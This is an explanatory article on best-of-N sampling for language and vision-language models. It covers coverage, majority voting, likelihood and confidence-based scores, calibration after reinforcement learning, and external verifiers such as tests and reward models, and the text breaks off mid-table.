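# Best-of-N sampling in language and vision-language models: scoring, self-verification bias and combining duplicate answers

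## Drawing several answers and keeping one

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program asks the model the same question N times, scores each complete response and returns the one with the highest score. People use it for mathematics problems, computer code, summaries and questions about images. It is a test-time scaling method, meaning that it spends extra computation when the model answers rather than during training. Each complete response, including its reasoning and result, is a *candidate*. The *final answer* is the short result at the end, such as a number or an option letter, and several candidates can share one.

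All of this depends on the fact that a model, asked the same thing twice, usually gives two different responses.

### How a model samples its text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the question and the text so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it.

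A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, so the most probable token is drawn more often. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, and repeated runs give the same text unless small numerical differences in the hardware change it. Best-of-N therefore needs a temperature above zero. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a total of p. Users do not always control these settings. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of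 Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had to sample Claude Sonnet 5 at its provider's default temperature because the interface they used rejects an explicit one.

Small differences early in a response grow because every later token depends on the earlier ones. If the most likely token has probability 0.8 at each of twenty points in a response, the chance of choosing it every time is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Most of the different choices change only the wording, but some change a step of the reasoning and with it the final answer.

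A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, samples its words in the same way. In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts them into lists of numbers, which the language model receives alongside the tokens of the question. The encoding is not random, so all N candidates start from the same representation of the picture. Their descriptions of it can still differ because the text is sampled, but drawing more candidates will not recover a detail that the encoder lost.

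### Best-of-N and majority voting

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a school mathematics problem that goes roughly like this: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get? The answer is 6. Best-of-N handles the question in three steps.

1. Draw N candidates from the model, with the same prompt and settings each time and with no candidate able to influence another.
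2. Give each candidate a score.
3. Find the candidate with the highest score and return its final answer.

Here is an invented run with N = 5 and scores between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Four dozen make 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 × 12 = 24 per batch; 24 × 4 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.70 |
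| 5 | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0.40 |

Best-of-N returns candidate 2 and its answer, 6. If the scorer had given candidate 3 a score of 0.95 and left the other four scores unchanged, best-of-N would have returned 3. Because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, one badly overrated candidate can make it return a wrong answer.

Majority voting ignores scores and returns the most frequent final answer, which in this run is 3, with three votes to two. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. But in the cookie example, three candidates misread the question in the same way, so the vote returns the wrong answer.

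Despite the name, the winning answer does not need more than half of the votes. An answer that turns up in 30% of candidates wins if no wrong answer reaches 30%. Majority voting does need final answers that a program can compare, which rules out summaries or essays, where no two candidates match. Best-of-N has no such restriction. (A hybrid, score-weighted voting, adds up the scores of the candidates that share a final answer.)

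Neither best-of-N nor majority voting is better on every benchmark. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 32 candidates per question from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a small verifier trained by the team to score the candidates for best-of-N. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single draw was correct 51.9% of the time, best-of-N 60.8% and majority voting 66.6%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, best-of-N and majority voting were nearly level, at 63.9% and 63.5%.

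### Coverage, and why it is a ceiling

Let p be the probability that one draw is correct on a particular question. One draw is wrong with probability 1 − p. Since no draw influences another, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one candidate is correct, which gives the *coverage*:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.3, the chance that all N = 8 draws are wrong is 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 0.94. Four draws give 0.76 and sixteen give 0.997. A harder question with p = 0.01 needs about 284 draws to reach 0.94. Coverage is also called pass@N and remains a standard measure. For example, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the formula to measure a model's capacity for reasoning.

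The formula holds for one question at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying it to a benchmark's average p overestimates coverage. Take two questions, one with p = 0.6 and one the model never solves. The average is 0.3, so the formula gives a coverage of 0.94 at eight draws. The true coverage is 0.50, because more draws never solve the second question. Bay and Yearick's data show the same overestimate on 500 competition problems. A model with one billion parameters solved about 27% of them per draw, which would put coverage at practically 1 after 256 draws, but the measured coverage was 0.88.

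Researchers measure coverage one question at a time. They draw a large pool of N candidates, count the correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain at least one correct candidate. For example, if 3 candidates in a pool of 10 are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct candidate, so the estimate for two draws is 24/45, or about 0.53. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Large Language Monkeys* on pools of up to 10,000 candidates.

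Coverage says only that a correct candidate exists. Somebody, or some program, still has to find it. If all N candidates are wrong, no scorer can help, so the accuracy of best-of-N can never exceed coverage. It equals coverage only when the scorer ranks a correct candidate first every time there is one. At the other extreme, a scorer whose numbers have nothing to do with correctness picks at random, and accuracy stays at p however large N becomes. (A scorer that favours wrong candidates does worse than that.)

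Most real scorers fall in between. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mathematics question that a small model answered correctly in 30% of draws, which matches the numbers above almost exactly. Eight draws already bring coverage to 0.94. With a reward model (a model trained to give better responses higher numbers) as the scorer, best-of-N was correct less than 80% of the time at every N tested. Correct and incorrect candidates received overlapping scores, and drawing more candidates did not remove the overlap.

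Generation and selection can improve at very different rates. Brown and colleagues sampled a model with eight billion parameters on 128 competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of their selection methods, which included majority voting and a reward model, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Selection works much better on tasks with an automatic check, since a proof checker or a good set of software tests is close to a perfect scorer and turns most of the coverage into accuracy.

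### Independent draws, shared mistakes

The draws are independent given the question, as the derivation assumed, because each run starts from the same prompt with fresh random numbers. Bay and Yearick checked this across five sessions of 256 draws per problem and found that success rates varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce.

Candidates that are independent in this sense can still agree on a wrong answer. If training has left a model with a misconception that gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9, three separate draws will all produce that answer 73% of the time. In the coverage formula, the misconception appears as a small p.

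Meyer and colleagues checked whether models repeat their wrong answers, using 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong, and four of those wrong answers came back in all three fresh draws. Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, and two came back in all three. These shares are rough because there were so few errors, but they show that candidates can all agree on a wrong answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They split each answer's error into a part shared by all of the model's answers to that question and a part specific to that answer. The answer-specific parts were essentially uncorrelated, as independence requires, but the shared part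 made up 90.6% of the variance in errors for the median model. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74 to 79% expected if there were no shared error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 changed the averaged result by at most about 1%.

Best-of-N can succeed where averaging fails, because a scorer can pick out a single correct candidate. These models were also fairly small and ran with extended reasoning switched off. But the pool must still contain a correct candidate, and raising the temperature is a weak way to get one when the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

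### Where the method came from

Generating many outputs and keeping the top-ranked one is older than large language models. Montgomery and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson, who re-ranked candidate grammatical analyses of sentences. The name "best-of-N" was in use by 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries at temperature 0.7, scored them with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and kept the highest-scoring one. They treated it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning because it left the summarising model unchanged.

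Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics problems a year later. They drew 100 candidates per problem, also at temperature 0.7, and had a second model estimate the probability that each was correct. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times bigger, though accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates. Wang and colleagues then used no scorer and chose an answer by vote among 40 draws, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the same problem set from 56.5% to 74.4%.

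Brown and colleagues increased the number of draws about a hundredfold and studied coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one draw, in its own right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests to check each repair, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

### Three sources of a score

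Most questions come with no test suite or proof checker, so the score has to come from another source. Token probabilities require the least extra computation because the model already computes them while sampling. A *likelihood score* combines them into one number per candidate, which is high when the model gave the text high probability.

An *external verifier* is any judge other than the model that wrote the candidate. It can be a program, a trained reward model or another language model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output only a score from those that first write a critique and derive the score from it.

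In *self-verification*, the model that wrote the candidates is then prompted to judge them. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes this as a model critiquing its own reasoning without outside feedback. The method needs no second model, but because the same weights produce both the candidates and the verdict, a misconception that appears in every candidate may well appear in the verdict too.

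## Scoring an answer by the model's own token probabilities

A likelihood score must combine hundreds or thousands of token probabilities into one number that is higher for correct candidates than for wrong ones.

### The log-likelihood and its length bias

Write x for the question and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the n tokens of a candidate c. The candidate's probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead:

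log P(c | x) = log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This sum is the candidate's *log-likelihood*. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds −0.11 and a token with probability 0.5 adds −0.69. No token can add more than zero, so the total never rises as the text gets longer. Shorter candidates therefore tend to score higher, whether or not they are correct.

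Suppose one candidate has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.20, and another has 120 tokens with an average of −0.10. Their total log-probabilities are −8 and −12, so the short candidate scores higher on the sum and is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the long one. The long candidate scores higher on the average because its typical token had a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the short one.

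The average is the *length-normalised* log-likelihood:

(1/n) · log P(c | x)

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average token log-probability. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is therefore also the one with the highest average log-probability.

Normalising probabilities by length can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues weighted each candidate's vote by its probability on the school mathematics problems. Weighting by the raw probability scored 59.9%, while weighting by the length-normalised probability scored 74.1%, no better than the 74.4% from a plain vote.

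The average log-probability can favour longer responses, even when the extra text is repetition. If a response has 50 tokens that average −0.30, and the model then repeats itself for 150 tokens that average −0.01 because repeated text is easy to predict, the total drops slightly, from −15 to −16.5, but the average improves from −0.30 to about −0.08. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) examined 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found that longer responses tended to get better average log-probabilities. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself or rambled.

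### Scoring the answer, with or without its reasoning

One way around the length of the reasoning is to leave it out and score only the final answer. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), which studies whether models keep to their answers under follow-up questions, has the model write "The correct answer: X" and computes

confidence = exp( (1/|S|) · Σ log p(w | the tokens before w) )

where the sum runs over the set S of tokens in that phrase, including the fixed words. The fixed words inflate the result. If each of the four fixed tokens has probability 0.99 and X has probability 0.5, the confidence comes out at 0.86. This does little harm to a ranking, since every candidate contains the same words, but 0.86 is no longer the probability of X.

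A more serious weakness is that the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. The score therefore measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, even if that reasoning is wrong. In the cookie problem, a candidate that misreads the recipe arrives at 48 ÷ 16, and after that the token "3" is almost certain. Its answer score can be as high as a correct candidate's.

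Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, therefore score the reasoning r and the final answer y together:

score = log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x)

The *a* in this score is a short added instruction to state the final answer. Without it, the score would be the ordinary log-likelihood of the reasoning followed by the answer. A model could continue a piece of reasoning in many ways, and the instruction makes the probabilities of different answers easier to compare. It requires one more pass through a model for each candidate, but that model can be smaller than the one that generated the reasoning. When Leang and colleagues generated reasoning with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and computed the answer term with smaller models, accuracy hardly changed.

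Leang and colleagues do not normalise the reasoning term by length, so the method keeps the preference for short text. The reasoning also has far more tokens than the answer, so its term tends to dominate, and the answer term mostly decides between candidates whose reasoning scores are close. The preference for short text helped in their experiments. With six candidates per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked ones averaged 16 sentences and were correct 53.3% of the time, while the bottom-ranked ones averaged 65 sentences and were correct 44.2% of the time. The reasoning in long responses had often gone wrong. The same preference would hurt on a problem that needs a long derivation. They also tested a length-normalised version, which gave similar results, and they recommend it for weaker models that are prone to long, circular text.

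To see how much each term contributes, they split candidates for competition mathematics problems at the median of each term. Candidates above the median on both terms were correct 71.7% of the time, compared with 62.2% for those above it only on the reasoning term, 39.0% for those above it only on the answer term, and 31.6% for those above it on neither. The reasoning term carries more information about correctness. But the comparison mixes candidates from different problems, and reasoning on easy problems tends to be short and confident. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in problem difficulty, which don't help in choosing among candidates for the same problem.

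*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes evaluating scores by *within-question discrimination*, which is how often a correct response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. A score that gave 0.9 to every candidate on easy questions and 0.3 to every candidate on hard ones would look excellent across a benchmark, but it couldn't help best-of-N choose among the candidates for any one question.

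### Self-certainty

The log-likelihood uses only the probability of the token that the program drew. Kang and colleagues use the whole distribution at each position. Their score, *self-certainty*, measures how far that distribution is from uniform, meaning one in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log( V · p(j | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

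where i runs over the n positions in the candidate and j over the vocabulary. At each position this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the score averages it over positions.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the divergence is 0 if all four have probability 0.25, 0.43 if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Every token has the same weight in the inner sum, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the score depends almost entirely on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. The score at each position is the same whichever token is drawn there, so drawing an unlikely token lowers a candidate's score only if it makes the model's later distributions flatter.

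In an example from Kang and colleagues, one response to a quadratic equation factors it wrongly at the start and then calculates flawlessly. Self-certainty stays lower over the later steps than in a correct solution, while perplexity is about the same for the later steps of both. Across their data, self-certainty was almost unrelated to response length. It was the only measure they tried whose selections kept improving up to 64 candidates; the others levelled off or got worse after 16. But picking the candidate with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting on questions with a definite answer.

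### The least confident stretch

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short breakdown. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for the weakest part of a response instead. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence for each position i, computed from the k most probable tokens there:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) · Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

A higher value means more confidence, despite the minus sign in the formula. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into a high value. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give 3.31, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.40.

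DeepConf then averages Cᵢ over overlapping windows of, for instance, 2,048 tokens. The candidate's score can be the value of its lowest window, the mean of its lowest tenth of windows, or the mean over its last 2,048 tokens. For example, a response whose four stretches have confidences of 12, 12, 12 and 12 has the same average as one with 14, 14, 14 and 6, but its lowest stretch is 12 rather than 6. Fu and colleagues report that sharp drops in confidence often come with repeated words such as "wait" and "however", and that errors tend to follow.

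A program can stop generating a candidate as soon as the model's confidence in any window of tokens falls below a threshold. Fu and colleagues set the threshold from 16 complete responses to the same question, and stopped drawing new responses once one answer held 95% of the confidence-weighted vote. With three models on four mathematics competitions, the stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 responses. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +7.8 percentage points.

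These experiments used confidence to filter and weight votes rather than to pick a single candidate, and most of the benefit came from filtering. For an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one competition, keeping only the most confident 10% of responses raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, while keeping 90% left it at 69.9%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, with 128 responses per question, scores of this type barely changed the outcome of a vote unless the program kept only the top 10%.

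### Cost and access

| Score | What the program needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, total or average | The probability of each drawn token | Almost none |
| Final answer only | The probability of each answer token | Almost none |
| Reasoning plus answer (PiCSAR) | The probabilities of the reasoning tokens, then of the answer after an added instruction | One more pass per candidate |
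| Self-certainty | The full distribution at every position | Little, but it must process V numbers per token |
| Least confident stretch (DeepConf) | The k highest probabilities at every position | Little; early stopping can save a great deal |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute all of these scores, and they work the same way for vision-language models, where the image is part of x. Self-certainty needs the full distribution, before top-k or top-p sampling removes tokens, because removed tokens have zero probability and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

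In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) scored candidates from open vision-language models by log-likelihood. They had to use an external verifier for the closed models they tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) because they could not obtain those models' internal confidence. An interface that returns only the probability of each drawn token is enough for log-likelihood, and one that also returns a few alternatives per position is enough for DeepConf, but neither is enough for self-certainty.

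### Why a likely text can be wrong

The log-likelihood measures how typical a text is of the model's output, which depends mostly on features unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

Suppose that at the decisive point in the cookie problem, the model gives the correct reading probability 0.4 and the misreading 0.6. Their log-likelihoods differ by about 0.4. If one candidate opens with a stock phrase of probability 0.5 and another with an unusual phrase of probability 0.05, the difference is 2.3, nearly six times as large, and it reflects only style. A response contains many such choices of wording and perhaps one or two choices that decide the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) addresses this problem by averaging the probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a response, on the grounds that many of the high-probability tokens are generic and are weak evidence of its quality.

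Removing the boilerplate would not help with a systematic error. A model with a misconception gives the mistaken step high probability, and the steps that follow from it are as predictable as those in a correct solution, so no part of the response has low confidence. Fu and colleagues name confident wrong reasoning as a key limitation of their method. On one competition, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 92.9% by majority vote and 88.9% after they kept only the 10% of responses with the most confident endings. On another, the same filter raised its score from 97.0% to 99.9%. The confidence scores alone can't be used to predict whether the filter will help or hurt.

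### The likeliest path and the likeliest answer

Even a perfect measurement of a candidate's probability leaves a problem, because many different candidates can lead to the same final answer. The probability that the model gives an answer is the sum over all of them:

P(answer A | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every candidate c whose final answer is A

Suppose a model can reach answer A by three paths, with probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and answer B by one path, with probability 0.15. The remaining 0.58 is spread over many unlikely paths to other answers, and none of those answers has a high total probability. The most likely single path leads to B, but A is the most likely answer because its paths add up to 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.27.

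Best-of-N scored by log-likelihood returns B whenever the path to B is among the candidates. The probability of that is 1 − 0.85^N, which is 0.73 for 8 draws and 0.96 for 20. If A is the correct answer, drawing more candidates makes the method more likely to return the wrong one.

Majority voting avoids this without using any probabilities. Each draw ends in A with probability 0.27, whichever of the three paths it takes, so the share of votes for A is an estimate of A's total. It estimates the total under the sampling settings in use, since the temperature changes the probabilities. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, set this out formally. The estimate is unbiased, and for an answer with true probability p its variance after N draws is

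p(1 − p) / N

With 100 draws, answer A gets 27 votes on average and answer B gets 15. The standard deviation of A's 12-vote lead is about 6, so A will nearly always win. With 8 draws, A's average lead is about one vote with a standard deviation of nearly two, so B will often win by chance.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two sources of information. They add the exact probability of each distinct sampled path to its answer's total, counting each path only once. In the example, the totals are exactly 0.27 and 0.15 once all four paths have appeared. The error of this estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, while the variance of a vote shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. On four mathematics benchmarks, their full method, which also discards improbable candidates, matched the best accuracy of plain voting with half as many draws or fewer.

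Zhou and colleagues point out that the exponential advantage depends on reasoning paths that have a noticeable probability, and long reasoning has no such paths. The 40-token candidate from earlier had a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. A 5,000-token response with an average log-probability of −0.10 per token has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. No realistic number of draws would produce it twice, and the paths in any sample make up a negligible part of their answers' total probability. Counting votes still finds the most likely answer because only the final answers have to repeat, though that answer can be wrong, as in the cookie example.

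### Calibration, and what reinforcement learning does to it

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often responses with that score are correct. For example, 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups responses by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

Best-of-N does not need calibrated scores, since halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the winner unchanged. Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold, for example to decide when to stop sampling or when to decline to answer.

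Path probabilities do badly by this standard. Zhou and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same four benchmarks and found an average calibration error of 73 percentage points for a score based on perplexity, against 13 for the share of votes. The answers selected by perplexity were correct 47% of the time on the easiest benchmark and 6% on the hardest. Accuracy plus calibration error comes to about 95 on all four, so if the score was too high throughout, it must have averaged close to 95% regardless of difficulty. This fits the argument about boilerplate, since most tokens are easy to guess even in a wrong solution.

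Vote shares can be much better calibrated, depending on how the model was trained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on open-ended questions. They drew 50 responses to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident.

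Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to the way they are trained. The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a continuation turns out to be right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.67 when the model predicts 0.6 and 0.98 when it predicts 0.9, so training favors accurate probabilities. For whole answers, the argument works only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, and calibration was worse with it. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but got well under 100% of the votes.

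Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard way to train reasoning models, creates a different incentive because the model typically earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 1, even though A is right only 60% of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also argues that rewarding only correctness encourages overconfident guessing, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that models trained this way can end up with much of their probability on single outputs.

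*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response unless the training objective also rewards variety. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, though nothing in the objective preserves that variety.

Their measurements show the effect in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked a confidence score computed from token probabilities. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, its average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. (They define the score as the product of the token probabilities. Values this high are implausible for a whole chain of reasoning, so the score probably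 covers a short span or involves some normalisation.)

Overall calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, closing part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also computed the error using only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy. That error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, with increases on all five mathematics benchmarks and on three code benchmarks.

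For best-of-N, the more relevant measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. After reinforcement learning, AUROC fell on four of the eight benchmarks and rose on the other four. The largest fall was from 0.759 to 0.693, on a mathematics competition, and the largest rise was from 0.659 to 0.788, on a set of programming problems. Training made the scores more overconfident on every benchmark but did not consistently make them worse at separating correct responses from wrong ones. Because AUROC compares responses across questions, it does not show how well the scores rank candidates for the same question.

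Training can also be designed to improve the scores. Ma and colleagues tested an existing variant of GRPO that adjusts the training objective according to token-based confidence. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average AUROC on the five mathematics benchmarks from 0.749 to 0.815 but lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 57.6%. Their own method avoids most of this loss by having the model state its confidence after its answer and rewarding that number separately, so the score does not use the token probabilities of the reasoning.

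## Scoring an answer with an external verifier

An external verifier needs only the question and the text of a candidate answer, not the answer's token probabilities. Programs can check answers almost exactly, but only on a few kinds of task. Language models can judge almost anything, though their judgments can be wrong.

### Programs that check an answer

A suite of unit tests scores a candidate program as a pass or a fail by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the expected one. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts its running maximum at zero. It works on any list that contains a positive number and fails on a list such as −3, −1, so it will pass a suite that has no all-negative list. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* that tests can also reject correct programs because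 of formatting or running time.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. It can't detect a mistake in translating the question from ordinary mathematics into that language, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

When a mathematics problem has a short answer, a program can compare the final answer with a reference. V and colleagues note that rule-based checkers can fail to recognise equivalent answers, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes". A bigger limitation for best-of-N is that new questions have no reference answer, so answer matching is mostly useful for labelling training data for other verifiers.

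Tests can help even without expected outputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes running all N candidate programs on the same inputs and scoring each one by agreement:

score of program i = Σ over inputs (number of candidates that give the same output as program i)

Suppose five programs return 7, 7, 7, 4 and 4 on one input and 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 on another. For each input, a program scores one point for every program that returns the same output, including itself. The third program is in the largest group both times and scores 3 + 3 = 6, while the other four score 5. This method extends majority voting to programs, and it will still select a program with a bug if most candidates share that bug.

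### Reward models that score the whole response

Most questions have no exact checker, so developers train a model to predict the result such a checker would give. They usually start from a language model and replace its output layer, which computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, with one that computes a single number. The resulting reward model processes the question and the complete response in one pass and outputs a score. Liu and colleagues describe two common training objectives.

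*Cross-entropy* uses responses with a label y, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a score r between 0 and 1,

loss = −[ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ]

A correct response with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 1.61. A wrong response with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30. Training lowers the total loss, which moves the score r towards the probability that the response is correct.

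The *pairwise preference loss*, also called the Bradley–Terry loss, uses two responses to the same question, a better one c⁺ and a worse one c⁻. For unrestricted scores R,

loss = −log σ( R(c⁺) − R(c⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the better response scores 2 and the worse one 1, the pairwise loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12 and 11 give the same loss as 2 and 1. A score of 2 can therefore mean different things on different questions, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable but does not affect best-of-N. The pairwise loss also suits tasks such as summarising, where people can say which text is better but cannot label either one as correct.

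Montgomery and colleagues trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. They collected one response from each of ten models to each of 32,000 mathematics problems and graded the final answers with a program. They dropped problems on which all ten models were right or all ten were wrong, since these contain no such pairs. The loss covered every possible pair for each remaining problem, so a problem with three correct responses and seven wrong ones gave 21 pairs. A penalty on large scores kept the scores centred near zero.

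A single score for a whole response does not show where an error is. When the training labels come from final answers, a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning also counts as correct. Reward models are also sensitive to unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. As the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring response is more likely to be one that the verifier overrates.

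### Reward models that score each step

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, takes the question and the reasoning so far and returns a score for the latest step. Training can use the same cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps.

Step labels are hard to get. People can mark each step by hand, but this is slow. The usual automatic method stops the solution after a step and has a language model finish it several times. If 3 of 8 continuations reach the known answer, the step is given the value 3/8, or is counted as correct because at least one succeeded. Both labels depend on whether the model can reach the answer from that point, which is different from whether the step is right. A wrong step can get a good label because a capable model may notice and repair the mistake, and a sound step can get a bad one if the model cannot complete the approach it begins.

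Generating all those continuations takes a lot of compute. In one project that Liu and colleagues cite, producing the training data took about 2,457 GPU-hours and training the reward model took about 120. Developers must also decide what counts as a step, and models divide their reasoning in different ways.

Liu and colleagues also collect direct comparisons between models that score each step and models that score the whole response. In a 2022 study on school mathematics, choosing among 96 candidates gave 85.9% accuracy with step scores and 85.2% with whole-response scores. The gap was wider in a 2023 study on harder competition problems, which used GPT-4 and 1,860 candidates per problem. Accuracy there was 78.2% with step scores and 72.4% with whole-response scores. Step scores may have helped more on these problems because long solutions have more places to go wrong.

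### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, so a program must combine the step scores. Common rules take the lowest score, the product of all the scores or the score of the last step. Here are three invented candidates for the cookie problem, each with three steps.

| Candidate | Step scores | Final answer | Minimum | Product | Last step |
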